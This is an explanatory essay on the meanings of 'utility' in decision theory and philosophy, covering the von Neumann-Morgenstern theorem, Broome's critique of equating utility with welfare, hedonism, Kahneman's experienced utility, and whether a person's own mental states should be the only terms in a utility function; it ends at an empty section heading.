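# Happiness, preference and welfare in utility functions: should a person's own mental states count?

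## Three meanings of the word utility

In decision theory and economics, a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Economists use such functions to model what people buy and how much risk they accept, and philosophers use them to spell out what it means to choose consistently. In an older sense, used by moral philosophers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, utility had to do with pleasure and happiness. Many writers also use the word for a person's welfare, which means how well a life goes for the person living it.

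The same choice can have higher utility in one of these senses and lower utility in another. Suppose a woman leaves a job she enjoys and moves home to nurse her father through a long illness. She has thought it over and prefers to go, so any function that represents her preferences gives going a higher number than staying. She correctly expects to be less happy. It is harder to say whether going is better for her, and her friends could disagree about that even if they agreed on what she will feel and what she prefers. Someone who says that the move "has more utility for her" might mean that she prefers it, that it is better for her, or that it will make her happier, and the last of these is false.

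### From pleasure to preference

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used "utility" to mean an object's tendency to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", which he treated as different names for the same thing. John Broome's *Utility* (1991) starts from this definition and notes that it only narrows the ordinary English meaning, usefulness. W. S. Jevons brought the definition into economics in the 1870s. According to Broome, after Jevons the word came to mean the good an object produces rather than its tendency to produce good, so "a person's utility" meant the good she got. The shift hardly matters to a hedonist like Jevons, who holds that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. On this view, a person's good is her balance of pleasure over pain, and Jevons explained economic behaviour as the attempt to maximise that balance.

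Later economists found that they could explain buying and selling without referring to pleasure. *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism* (Benicourt, 2008) quotes a passage in which Arthur Cecil Pigou observed that the money a person will pay for a thing measures how much she wants it, which may differ from the satisfaction she gets once she has it. English-speaking economists were using "utility" for the strength of the want, although the word suggested the satisfaction, so Pigou proposed "desiredness" instead. Economists adopted the distinction without the new word. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later called the satisfaction "experienced utility" and the want "decision utility". From Vilfredo Pareto onwards, and especially after John Hicks's work of 1939, economists treated a utility function as a convenient mathematical record of preferences. On this modern definition,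 one thing has more utility for a person than another if and only if she prefers it. People therefore "maximise utility" by definition, whatever their motives, and this is as true of the woman who goes home to her father as of a miser.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

A function that only has to put outcomes in order leaves a lot of freedom. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 record this, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1. The sizes of the gaps mean nothing. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to give the gaps a meaning, by looking at preferences between gambles as well as between sure things. (Frank Ramsey had worked out a version earlier, and few people noticed.)

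Their theorem concerns a person who ranks lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. It makes four assumptions about her ranking. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, she is indifferent between B and some lottery that gives either A or C. This rules out any outcome so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Independence means that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same in both cases, whatever it contains and whatever the percentages.

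Given these axioms, there is a function u on outcomes such that she ranks lotteries by their average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. In symbols, she finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when

Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x),

where the sums run over all the outcomes x. Broome's name for a function with this property is expectational utility; most economists say von Neumann-Morgenstern utility.

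Suppose a woman's best outcome is a week in Tokyo, with a utility of 1, and her worst is a week at home, with a utility of 0. The utility of a week in Lisbon is the chance of Tokyo, with home as the alternative, that she would find exactly as good as Lisbon for certain. If that chance is 60%, Lisbon has a utility of 0.6. This method doesn't involve asking how much she would enjoy Lisbon.

The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by the same positive constant and then add another constant, the new function ranks every lottery as the old one did. For example, multiplying by 50 and adding 10 changes the utilities of home, Lisbon and Tokyo from 0, 0.6 and 1 to 10, 40 and 60. This changes the ratios between utilities, so it makes no sense to say that Tokyo has so many times the utility of Lisbon. But the ratios between differences in utility stay the same,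 because subtracting one utility from another removes the added constant, and dividing one difference by another removes the multiplier. The step from home to Lisbon was 1.5 times the step from Lisbon to Tokyo before the change (0.6 against 0.4), and it still is (30 against 20). Similarly, whether today is twice as hot as yesterday depends on whether we measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but if the temperature rose twice as much today as it did yesterday on one scale, it did on the other too.

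Ratios of differences are therefore the only meaningful feature of the size of the numbers in an expectational utility function, and economists call such a function cardinal. The ratio of 1.5 restates the odds, 60 to 40, at which this woman would stake a sure week in Lisbon on getting to Tokyo. The theorem does not establish whether the ratio also measures how much better off each trip would make her.

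### From preference to good

In *Lessons from economics*, Broome accuses economists of having answered that further question without noticing. He says they tend to assume that a person's preferences and her good always rank things in the same order, either because they think her good consists in getting what she prefers or because they think people choose by asking what is best for themselves. Broome thinks the double use of "utility" encourages this assumption. He regards a second one as much more damaging. Because they are used to calling a person's good her "utility", many economists take her expectational utility function to measure how much good she gets. They assume that u = aw + b, where w is the amount of good and a is positive, so that equal steps in utility are equal steps in good.

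An expectational utility function assigns a gamble the average utility of its outcomes, so a person who has one is by definition neutral about risk to utility. It does not follow that she is neutral about risk to her good, a claim Broome calls Bernoulli's Hypothesis. On Broome's diagnosis, the claim seems to follow because "utility" is also used as a name for her good.

The name comes from Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 was trying to explain why nobody would pay a large sum to play a coin game whose average money prize is infinite (the St Petersburg paradox). He proposed valuing a gamble by the average *emolumentum* it yields rather than the average money. The standard English translation of 1954 uses "utility" for this Latin word, though Broome thinks "good" or "benefit" would be closer. On Bernoulli's view, a person can rationally prefer $100 for sure to an even chance of $200 or nothing,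 since the second hundred dollars may do her less good than the first. He allowed people to dislike risk to their money but still assumed that they were neutral about risk to their good.

Without the second assumption, a person's utility could be the square root of her good, u = √w. If she is offered either one unit of good for certain or an even chance of two units or none, the sure unit has a utility of √1 = 1, and the gamble has an expected utility of ½√2 + ½√0, or about 0.71. She takes the sure unit, although the average amount of good is one unit either way. She is indifferent between the gamble and half a unit for certain, and would want about a 71% chance of two units before giving up the sure one. Her preferences satisfy all four axioms, and u represents them expectationally. But u does not measure her good, because going from no units to one adds 1 to her utility and going from one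 to two adds only 0.41, even though both add the same amount of good.

It is hard to say what mistake this person is making. Broome asks us to suppose that the goodness of a day is the number of hours spent thinking about deep problems in philosophy. Bernoulli's Hypothesis then implies that an hour for certain is no better than a coin toss between two hours and none. Broome says the certain hour is quite plausibly better.

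Kenneth Arrow saw the gap in 1951. He remarked that one could replace the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale with its square and describe the person as maximising the expected value of the square root of her utility. Provided no number on the original scale is negative, the squared scale puts sure outcomes in the same order, and the square-root rule yields the same choices between gambles. In the example above, the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale is √w, and squaring it gives w, the scale that measures the person's good. Each scale, paired with its own rule, therefore predicts her behaviour equally well. The von Neumann-Morgenstern scale has the simpler rule, but that is only a reason of convenience for using it, and Arrow concluded that the theorem "has nothing to do with welfare considerations". Leonard Savage, another founder of modern decision theory, gave a related warning, which *Expected utility*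 (2002) quotes, against confusing the function with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations".

By contrast, John Harsanyi insisted in 1975 that utility functions do more than record a taste for gambling, since they "express the subjective importance people attach to their various needs and interests". His work on social choice depends on adding up people's utilities. Broome replies that Harsanyi has mistaken a technical term for ordinary English, because the theory defines a utility function as a record of preferences under risk. Broome finds the same assumption among philosophers, in a 2009 paper by Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve that uses "utility" for how well a person's life is going and also takes it to be expectational.

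Harsanyi has better defences than the one he gave, because the square-root example assumes units of good without explaining where they come from. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Hilary Greaves argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to an exact quantity. People could say that one outcome was better for someone than another, but "twice as much better" was indeterminate between several possible scales. On her view, Harsanyi proposed a way of making a vague word exact. He did not confuse expectational utility with some other quantity of well-being, because there was no other determinate quantity. Greaves calls the criticism of Harsanyi by the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark "a semantic storm in a teacup". Those critics can't easily rely on Arrow for support, since he also described cardinal utility under certainty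 as meaningless.

Broome offers an argument on Harsanyi's behalf. Suppose outcome x is better for a person than y, y is better for her than z, and y for certain is better for her than an even chance of x or z. The possible loss, from y down to z, then counts for more than the possible gain, from y up to x. If a larger quantity of good just means one that counts for more when we weigh the two, the loss is larger than the gain. Expectational utility gives the same result, since u(y) > ½u(x) + ½u(z) rearranges to u(y) − u(z) > u(x) − u(y). Broome admits that this argument is weak on its own, since the gamble might instead be worse because risk to one's good is itself bad. He thinks a theorem of Harsanyi's from 1955 strengthens it. Under three fairly plausible premises, the same utilities, added across people, also determine which distributions of good among people are better. Because the utilities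 then serve both purposes, the case for treating them as the measure of good is stronger, though one can still reject it.

The most recent attempt to resist is the economist Franz Dietrich's *Welfare vs. Utility* (2026). The paper treats expectational utility as a combination of the welfare a person gets from an outcome and her attitude to risk in welfare, and shows that the same utility curve over wealth allows quite different splits between the two. For a simple example, let m be wealth and suppose a person's choices between money gambles fit u = √m.

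| Good she gets from wealth | Utility as a function of good | Her attitude to risk in her good |
|---|---|---|
| w = m | u = √w | averse |
| w = √m | u = w | neutral (Bernoulli's Hypothesis) |
| w = m^(3/4) | u = w^(2/3) | slightly averse |
| w = m² | u = w^(1/4) | strongly averse |

Every row gives u = √m, so her choices between money gambles can't show which row describes her. In the bottom row, each extra dollar does her more good than the last, but she still avoids gambles because she strongly dislikes taking risks with her own good.

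Dietrich still treats welfare as measurable, but replaces neutrality with the weaker assumption that a person's attitude to risk in welfare stays the same at every level. If an even chance of 1 or 2 units is as good for her as 1.4 for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as 2.4. Her preferences then determine her welfare almost as fully as they would under Bernoulli's Hypothesis, leaving one more number open, the strength of her aversion or attraction to risk. This assumption is also substantive, and the square-root chooser violates it. She values an even chance of two units or none at 0.5, and an even chance of three or one at nearly 1.9, where a constant attitude would require 1.5.

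Greaves seems right that part of this dispute is about how to fix a scale, but that helps less than it may appear to. Greaves starts from a ranking of outcomes by how good they are for a particular person and asks what numbers to attach to it, whereas the utility function of decision theory usually starts from a ranking by preference. As Dietrich points out, we can infer from a person's choices how her welfare compares between options only if she is pursuing her own welfare when she chooses. Suppose the woman who nurses her father is worse off for going. She prefers going to staying, so her utility function ranks the two options in the opposite order from how good they are for her, and no choice of scale will make the two rankings agree. This gap between what a person prefers and what is good for her matters more to the question of what belongs in a utility function than the shape of the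 curve that relates utility to good.

Broome recommends that we stop using "utility" for a person's good, since "good", "wellbeing" and "benefit" already have that meaning. Amartya Sen (1991) replied to Broome's essay within the year in *Utility: Ideas and Terminology*, citing classical writers on pleasure, among them Bentham, Edgeworth and Sidgwick, and modern economists of preference such as Samuelson and Debreu. Broome (1991) answered in *A Reply to Sen*. In his books, Sen treats the word as having several established meanings. He writes in *Development as Freedom* that utility in Bentham's tradition is pleasure, happiness or satisfaction, while in modern forms of utilitarianism it is often the fulfilment of desire or some representation of a person's choices. Benicourt disputes this history at least as it concerns Sidgwick, whom Sen places at the head of the desire-fulfilment tradition.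 Sidgwick defined the greatest happiness as the greatest attainable surplus of pleasure over pain, and by pleasure he meant every kind of agreeable feeling. On that evidence, Benicourt has the stronger case about Sidgwick. Still, Sen fairly describes how people now use the word, and Broome's advice is a sensible response to that usage. Below, "utility" without an adjective always means the number that represents preferences.

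### When a feeling is a term

A utility function defined by preference can still include feelings, because people have preferences about how they feel. Each feature of an outcome that the function depends on is called a term. A friend's health might be one term and one's own mood another. A person's mood is a term in her utility function unless she is always indifferent between outcomes that differ only in her mood.

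Suppose we score a friend's health, f, and a woman's own mood, m, from 0 to 10. In one outcome, her friend has recovered, but she has lost touch with him and is rather low, so f = 8 and m = 3. In the other, he is still ill, but she is delighted because she wrongly believes he has recovered, so f = 4 and m = 9. If her utility function is U = 3f + m, the outcomes score 27 and 21, and she prefers the one where he is well. If it is U = m, they score 3 and 9, and she prefers the other. If it is U = f, she again prefers his recovery, and her mood doesn't count at all. Her feelings in each outcome are the same under all three functions, which differ in how much those feelings count in the ranking. The 27 is a score for the whole outcome, not a measure of her feelings, which contribute 3 points to it.

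(Terms need not add up as neatly as this. She might care about her own mood only once her friend is out of danger, and mood would still be a term.)

People may feel glad when they get what they want without having wanted the gladness itself. The woman may be glad to hear that her friend is better because she cared about his health all along. Her gladness might be a further term in her utility function or only a side effect, and the fact that she feels it does not settle which. *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (Broome 1993) argues that welfare economists sometimes mistake what causes a preference for what the preference is about. For example, a man in a gloomy mood may prefer to stay at home this evening. His gloom explains the preference, but the object of his preference is being at home, and he may not be ranking evenings by how gloomy he will be during them. A mental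 state is a term only when it is part of the outcomes that the person is ranking.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms do not restrict what the terms of a utility function can be. They require consistent preferences, which someone who seeks only her own pleasure can have as easily as someone who cares only about her friend. So the theorem does not determine whether a person's own mental states should make up her whole utility function, be one term among several, or have no special place in it, or whether knowledge can be valuable for its own sake. The answer may also depend on what the function is for. A function meant to represent someone's values has to match what she cares about, while a function meant to measure her welfare has to match what is good for her. A theory on which only feelings count could be right about one of these and wrong about the other.

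## The view that only a person's own experiences count

Bentham opened his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by placing mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain, and pleasure". He wrote that they alone show us what we ought to do and determine what we will do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* points out, this combines ethical hedonism, the claim that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, with psychological hedonism, the claim that only they move us to act. Hedonism about welfare, the view Jevons held, is part of ethical hedonism.

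Henry Sidgwick accepted the ethical theory but rejected the psychological one. He thought that pleasure was the only ultimate good, but that people often want other things. If psychological hedonism is true, everyone's preferences depend only on their own feelings, and a utility function that represents those preferences needs no other terms. If hedonism is true only of welfare, a woman's own good depends only on her feelings, but her utility function can still include her father's health.

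### The case for hedonism

A man who wants money may say that he wants it for a house by the sea, and that he wants the house because he would enjoy living there. It would be odd to then ask what the enjoyment is for. Hedonists infer that pleasure explains the value of everything else we call good. This argument is most convincing to people whose reasons always end with pleasure. Someone who values friendship for its own sake can reply that hers sometimes don't.

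John Stuart Mill argued, in Sumner's (1996) reconstruction, that only happiness is desirable as an end and that happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain, so only pleasure is good in itself. Depending on what "happiness" means, one premise or the other assumes hedonism. If it means a life that goes well, almost everyone will agree that happiness is what we should want for a person, but the second premise, that such a life consists of pleasure, assumes hedonism. If it means a pleasant state of mind, the second premise is obviously true, but the first, that nothing else is desirable as an end, assumes hedonism.

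Hedonism also draws appeal from a question in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*: how could anything benefit me except in so far as I enjoy it? Suppose a stranger on a train silently admires a woman's coat, and she never finds out. It is hard to see how this makes her life better for her. According to a principle called the experience requirement, something can benefit a person only if it affects her experiences. Bramble (2016) bases a defence of hedonism on this principle. Sidgwick, in a similar spirit, did not think it reasonable to produce beauty where nobody could ever contemplate it. G. E. Moore replied that a beautiful world with no minds in it would still be better than a heap of filth. A hedonist about welfare can agree with Moore, because such a world could be better without being better for anyone.

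The requirement should be that if two lives feel exactly the same from the inside, from beginning to end, they are equally good for the people who live them. If it were instead that only felt harms can be bad for us, a hedonist would have to call a painless death harmless, because death ends experience. Bradley (2009), in *Well-Being and Death*, argues both that pleasure is what makes a life go well and that death is bad for the person who dies, because it deprives her of more good life. The harm is the difference between the experiences she had and those she would have had.

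So stated, the requirement supports any mental-state theory, not only those based on pleasure. The philosopher Richard Kraut holds that conscious experience is the only thing good for us in itself, but he doesn't think pleasure is the only thing that makes an experience good. Theunissen points out that, on this wider view, whether your friends actually care for you, or whether anyone reads the work you gave your best years to, makes no difference to how well your life goes as long as your experience is the same. Many people find that much harder to accept than the case of the coat. Anyone who uses the experience requirement as a premise has to accept both conclusions, so the requirement can't settle the dispute by itself.

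In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* (2023), Sharon Rawlette imagines a scientist listing the qualities of conscious experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette thinks that we get the idea of something being good or bad in itself from these feelings. A creature that never felt either might still pursue some things and avoid others, but it would not understand what it means for anything to justify doing so. On this view, pleasure is intrinsically good by definition.

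Moore argued against all such definitions of "good". He said that "Is pleasure good?" seems to be a real question, whereas "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not, so "good" and "pleasant" can't mean the same thing. Rawlette replies that "good" is ambiguous. A pleasure may lead to misery later or reveal a nasty character, so we can sensibly ask whether it is good overall. But she thinks we can't sensibly say that pleasant feelings are bad in themselves in every way. On her view, even a torturer's pleasure has the same intrinsic value as the pleasure of nursing an injured bird if it feels as good, although the disposition that produces it does enormous harm.

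Other philosophers, including Sharon Street, think that pain is bad because of our attitude to it. Rawlette responds that some patients on morphine, and some who have had a lobotomy, report that they still feel the sensation of pain but that it no longer feels bad. She thinks they have lost a feeling of badness that is distinct from any tendency to avoid the sensation. She also describes how Paul Brand, a doctor, made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet. When the signals warned them that they were injuring themselves, they carried on. Brand's team then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that could still feel it, and the patients switched it off. This is good evidence that pain motivates people in a way that a neutral warning does not. It is weaker evidence about why pain is bad, since Street would also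 expect people to switch off something they strongly wanted to stop.

Even if Rawlette is right about how pleasure and pain feel, her argument shows only that pleasure is one good thing. Showing that nothing else is good takes a further argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hedonism makes this objection to every argument from how pleasure feels. *Against meta-ethical hedonism* similarly concludes that even the most promising view of this kind gives little support to hedonism in particular.

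The argument also does not favour a person's own pleasure over other people's. If pain is bad because of how it feels, it is just as bad when someone else feels it, and Rawlette concludes that everyone has reason to relieve it. A woman who accepted this and wanted her utility function to reflect it would give her neighbour's toothache as much weight as her own. Her function would depend only on mental states, but most of them would be other people's. To get from hedonism to a function of her own feelings alone, one has to add that the function is supposed to measure her welfare, or that she is an egoist.

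### Adding up the moments

Bentham measured a pleasure mainly by its intensity and duration. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, turned this into a formal theory. They were reacting against economists who ignored felt pleasure because they thought that nobody could measure it and that people's choices already revealed it. Their counterexample to the second claim is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

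The theory's basic quantity is instant utility, which is how good or bad a person feels at a particular moment. Researchers can ask people to report it or estimate it from facial expressions and other physical signs. Remembered utility is how the person later judges an episode. Total utility is how the person ought to judge it, given the whole record of instant utility. In studies that included short films and colonoscopies, Kahneman and his co-authors had found that remembered utility depends little on how long an experience lasts, so they wanted a standard that did not rely on memory.

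They derive the standard from axioms. Adding a stretch of neutral experience, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves total utility unchanged. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total. And if we replace one part of an episode with a part that has higher total utility, the total for the whole episode goes up. Given these assumptions, there is a function v, with v(0) = 0, that never decreases as instant utility rises, such that total utility ranks episodes by

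∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t. If differences in instant utility are also meaningful, so that a rise from 2 to 3 is as large as a rise from 6 to 7, a further axiom lets us drop v and add up instant utility itself.

Take a day out in the hills, rated on a scale where 0 is neutral:

| Part of the day | Hours | Instant utility | Hours × instant utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking up in the sun | 2 | +3 | +6 |
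| Walking down in cold rain | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| Supper by the fire | ½ | +6 | +3 |
| Total | 3½ | | +5 |

The total would still be 5 if the same three stretches of feeling came in reverse order. The date makes no difference either, because the theory gives an hour at a certain level of feeling the same weight whenever it occurs. Economists usually allow people to discount the future, which Kahneman and colleagues explain by the economists' focus on decisions. A person makes a decision at a particular moment, and from that moment tomorrow matters more than next year, but the total utility of an episode isn't assessed from any particular moment.

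The zero point matters much more here than it did for von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theory lets us add a constant to every utility without changing anything. If we added 10 to every rating in the table, the day would score 40 instead of 5, and long episodes would gain more than short ones. So this view needs a real neutral point. Its defenders compare pleasure with temperature. If you put one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer pail, after a while neither hand feels hot or cold. Different conditions produce the same neutral feeling, and that feeling can anchor the scale.

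Even with a fixed zero, ratings that only rank moments may not determine whether the day was good on balance. Suppose the correct v keeps the positive ratings the same and triples the negative ones. The rain then counts for −12, and the day scores −3. So someone who says the day was worth it is comparing how bad the rain was with how good the sun and the fire were, not just ranking the moments.

One might object that the parts of a day affect each other. A strenuous afternoon walk is less appealing to someone who has played tennis all morning than to someone who has sat at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues accept that the value of an activity can depend on earlier activities, but not that the value of a feeling can depend on earlier feelings. If the tennis makes the walk less enjoyable, the walk's instant utility is already lower, so we don't need to correct for the tennis again. They would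 presumably say the same to philosophers who think that a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if the two contain equal amounts of good. Any hope or disappointment that comes with the change is already counted, but those philosophers may think that the direction of a life matters beyond how it feels.

This defence works for a whole life, but it is less helpful for valuing one part of it. Suppose a party gives a man 4 hours at +5, and a quiet evening would have given him 4 hours at +3. The party's total is 20, against 12 for the quiet evening. But he then has 3 hours of hangover at −4 instead of a normal morning at +1, which changes the totals to 8 and 15. He may also have looked forward to the party for a week, and he may remember it fondly, or wince at it, for years. *Back to Bentham?* allows for some of this, since it treats a safari in Kenya and the later evenings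 of slides and stories as one outcome. But it isn't clear how far an outcome should extend. Each extension includes more of the effects, and only a record of the rest of his life is sure to include them all. So even if hedonism is true, a perfect measurement of how the party felt at the time can't establish whether going was better for him.

The theory also needs one scale for every kind of feeling. Kahneman and colleagues think that what all pleasures share is easy to recognise, and Rawlette cites experiments by Michel Cabanac in which people rated very different pleasures and discomforts on a common scale, then tended to choose the combination with the highest sum. But many philosophers can't find a single feeling that is present in both a hot bath and a good argument. Some of them instead define pleasure by an attitude, as Chris Heathwood does when he counts a sensation as a pleasure if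 the person wants to be having it while she has it. That would keep the common scale, but instant utility would then partly record what people want. People can also fail to notice, and so to report, how they feel. In Daniel Haybron's example, a man has stopped noticing the whine of his refrigerator's motor. When the noise stops, he finds the silence glorious, which suggests that the noise had been bothering him all along, though he might not have mentioned it if asked.

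If we add up instant utility over time, enough of a small pleasure can also outweigh a good human life. Suppose a woman lives for 80 years at an average of +5, and an oyster lives indefinitely with a faint pleasure of +0.01. The oyster's total overtakes hers after 40,000 years. Some hedonists accept this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being notes. Mill tried to avoid it by saying that some pleasures are of a higher quality, but he then has to explain how quality can add value without adding pleasure.

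Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin restricted their analysis to situations in which a "separate value judgment" makes experienced utility a relevant criterion, and added that such situations do not cover all human outcomes. They therefore did not claim that the outcome with the higher total utility is always better. The judgement is easy when a patient chooses between two anaesthetics that differ only in how much the operation will hurt. It is much harder for the woman who leaves her job to nurse her father. She could use the theory to add up her feelings under each option, but the axioms do not show that she should choose the option with the higher total.

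### The mother who helps her son

If psychological hedonism is true, that reason is unnecessary, because people already decide in this way. A mother might spend her savings on treatment for her son, and a friend might tell her that she is really doing it for her own happiness, since she will be overjoyed if he recovers and miserable if he doesn't. The friend may be right about how she will feel, and may conclude that the son's health is in her utility function only as a means to her own pleasure.

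Joseph Butler, an English bishop, answered this in the early eighteenth century. He observed that people desire particular things, such as esteem or knowledge, and that the pleasure of getting them depends on having wanted them. The mother will be overjoyed because she cares about her son. If she cared only about her own happiness, the news that he was well would please her no more than the same news about a stranger. David Hume added more examples, including hunger, ambition, revenge and the wish for another person's happiness. Revenge shows that a desire for something other than one's own pleasure need not be admirable, since a man may ruin himself to ruin his enemy.

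The hedonist can reply by distinguishing basic from non-basic desires. A desire is basic if the person has it independently of any thought about what else the desired thing will bring about. A hedonist can agree that the mother wants her son to recover and still say that this desire is non-basic, because she wants his recovery only for the happiness it will bring her. Butler's argument does not quite rule this out. Sugar gives us pleasure without our having to care about sugar first, and perhaps a son's recovery gives a mother pleasure in the same way. But this is a surprising hypothesis about mothers, and it needs evidence. The friend's remark provides none, since a mother who cares about her son for his own sake would also be overjoyed.

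The hypothesis is hardest to believe when people give up their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hedonism describes a soldier who accepts a painful death to save her comrades. If she expects an afterlife, the hedonist can appeal to its joys. If she doesn't, the pleasure has to come in the moments before she dies. Peter de Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong, objects that nobody could feel a lifetime's worth of satisfaction in so short a time. As a rough estimate, if she would otherwise have lived 40 more years, with 16 waking hours a day at an average of +2, she is giving up about 467,000 units. To make up for that in one minute, her satisfaction would have to reach about +28 million, on a scale where an excellent supper gets +6.

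Readers of the post suggested some better explanations for hedonists to use. Perhaps she would feel guilty for the rest of her life if she survived. That may be true in some cases, but the guilt would have to be bad enough to make those 40 years worse than nothing, and what she cares about would have to explain the guilt. Or perhaps she already enjoys thinking of herself as someone who would die for others. This second explanation changes the theory. A pleasant thought may cause her choice, but it doesn't follow that she is choosing in order to have pleasant thoughts. As Broome observed about the gloomy man who stays at home, a preference need not be about whatever causes it.

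With enough ingenuity, one can find some pleasure behind any action, but one can also find some contribution to survival or self-improvement. Being able to find pleasure behind every action is therefore little reason to believe that pleasure is the only motive. Psychological hedonism could still be true, but it seems unlikely given how people ordinarily behave.

### Whether the mind screens off the world

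De Blanc is mainly concerned with a different argument, which does not rely on facts about human motives. It concludes that a utility function must be perception-determined, meaning that it depends only on what the agent will perceive or feel. Such a function could measure pleasure minus pain, but not the number of people alive. The argument starts from the fact that the outside world can affect a person's decision only through her mind. Once we know her complete state of mind, further facts about the world don't help us predict what she will decide, so her mind "screens off" the world. According to the argument, the input to her utility function must therefore be a state of mind, and when she compares outcomes she can compare only the experiences she expects to have.

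De Blanc answers that this confuses the mind doing the calculating now with the future mind it imagines. When someone evaluates a plan, she pictures the futures that might follow, gives each a utility, and averages the utilities, weighted by probability. All of this happens in her present mind, but the futures she pictures contain other people and things as well as her future self, and she can base the utilities on any of them. De Blanc's example is the number of people who have ice cream cones. Such preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms just as well as a preference for pleasure.

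One reader objected that an agent has only its sense data, so it must reconstruct the world from them before it can apply a utility function to the world. Any function of the world that the agent can calculate is therefore also a function of its sense data, and de Blanc's distinction between the two seems to disappear.

The objection is correct about the perceptions a person has already had. Let e be all her evidence so far, and w a way the world might turn out. The expected utility of an action a is

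Σ P(w | e, a) U(w),

and for a given action this depends on nothing but e. But a perception-determined utility function depends on the perceptions she is going to have. It must give the same utility to any two outcomes that will feel the same to her, and nothing about her reliance on evidence requires that.

A case adapted from the comments on de Blanc's post shows the difference. The mother's son will stay ill unless he has an operation, which has an 80% chance of curing him. She can instead take a drug that will make her believe for the rest of her life that he is well, and forget that she took it. Suppose she can't do both, and that her experiences will otherwise be the same. If her utility function gives 10 to his recovery and 0 to his illness, the operation has an expected utility of 8 and the drug has an expected utility of 0.

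Suppose that her function is perception-determined, with a value G for the experience of his seeming well and B for the experience of his seeming ill. She prefers the operation to doing nothing only if 0.8G + 0.2B > B, which means that G > B. But then G > 0.8G + 0.2B, so she must prefer the drug to the operation. She therefore cannot prefer the operation to both alternatives, whatever the values of G and B. A mother who cares about her son can have this preference. She needs no special access to the world to choose correctly, because she can read the label on the bottle before she decides.

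In ordinary life the two kinds of function often lead to the same choice, because the usual way to make a son seem well is to make him well. This may be why the sense-data objection sounds convincing, and it helps explain why a theorist might assume a perception-determined function for convenience. Another reader pointed out that some AI researchers had done so to prove theorems, without being confused about the alternatives.

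De Blanc shows in his reply that a person's utility function can depend on the world, but he leaves open whether it should. A commenter on his post asks whether you would kill someone for $100 if you would then forget the killing and could never find out about it. A man who cares only about his own future experiences and would enjoy spending the money should say yes, assuming there are no other consequences for him. His preferences violate none of the axioms, so any objection to them has to come from ethics.

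## The view that utility ranks whatever a person prefers

On the standard view in modern decision theory, a utility function represents whatever a person prefers, whether that is pleasure, money, revenge or the survival of the Siberian tiger. The man who would kill for $100 and forget it has a utility function, as does a woman who would refuse, and the view does not count this as a defect. A person's feelings count for exactly as much as she cares about them. If her function is U = 3f + m, where f is her friend's health and m is her own mood, a point of f is worth three points of m only because she would trade them at that rate.

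Utility in this sense covers more than we would ordinarily call desire. A man may get up at six out of a sense of duty although he badly wants to stay in bed. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of notes on decision theory, counts that sense of duty as part of his utility function, along with cravings, terror, love and his idea of the kind of person he wants to be. Schwarz prefers a single function to separate ones for moral and emotional concerns because a person facing a decision can't take one option on moral grounds and a different one on emotional grounds. She weighs the considerations against each other, and the function records the result without describing how she reached it.

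### Why the axioms leave the content open

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms concern only how preferences fit together. To see how little this rules out, take some quantity that nobody cares about, such as the number of red cars in Belgium, and imagine a man who ranks every lottery by the average number of red cars it would produce. His ranking is complete and transitive because numbers are. It is continuous because, as we shift probability from a bad outcome to a good one, the average passes through every value in between. And if A has a higher average than B (call the averages a and b), then

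0.3a + 0.7c > 0.3b + 0.7c

whatever c is, so his ranking satisfies independence. The same proof works if we replace red cars with hours of pleasure. As far as the axioms are concerned, a hedonist and the man who cares about red cars are equally rational.

In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Ralph Wedgwood makes a similar point about money. If "preferring" A just meant expecting more money from A, everyone's preferences would automatically obey the axioms, but they would no longer have much to do with sensible choice. Nobody with such "preferences" would pay more for insurance than it returns on average, so insurers would go out of business. A theorist therefore can't pick a convenient quantity, whether money or pleasure, and declare that it is what people prefer.

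A hedonist might accept that people can care about things other than their own pleasure, but say that it is irrational to do so. In reply, Schwarz asks where the fault would lie. Suppose a woman gives up some comfort to relieve other people's pain, and she is right about what will help and does it efficiently. If anything is wrong with her, it is her goals. But if we define utility as pleasure, we have to say that she fails to maximise expected utility, which makes a complaint about her goals look like a complaint about her reasoning. The preference view still allows critics to fault her goals, but they have to give an argument against them.

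### Doubled happiness for five deaths

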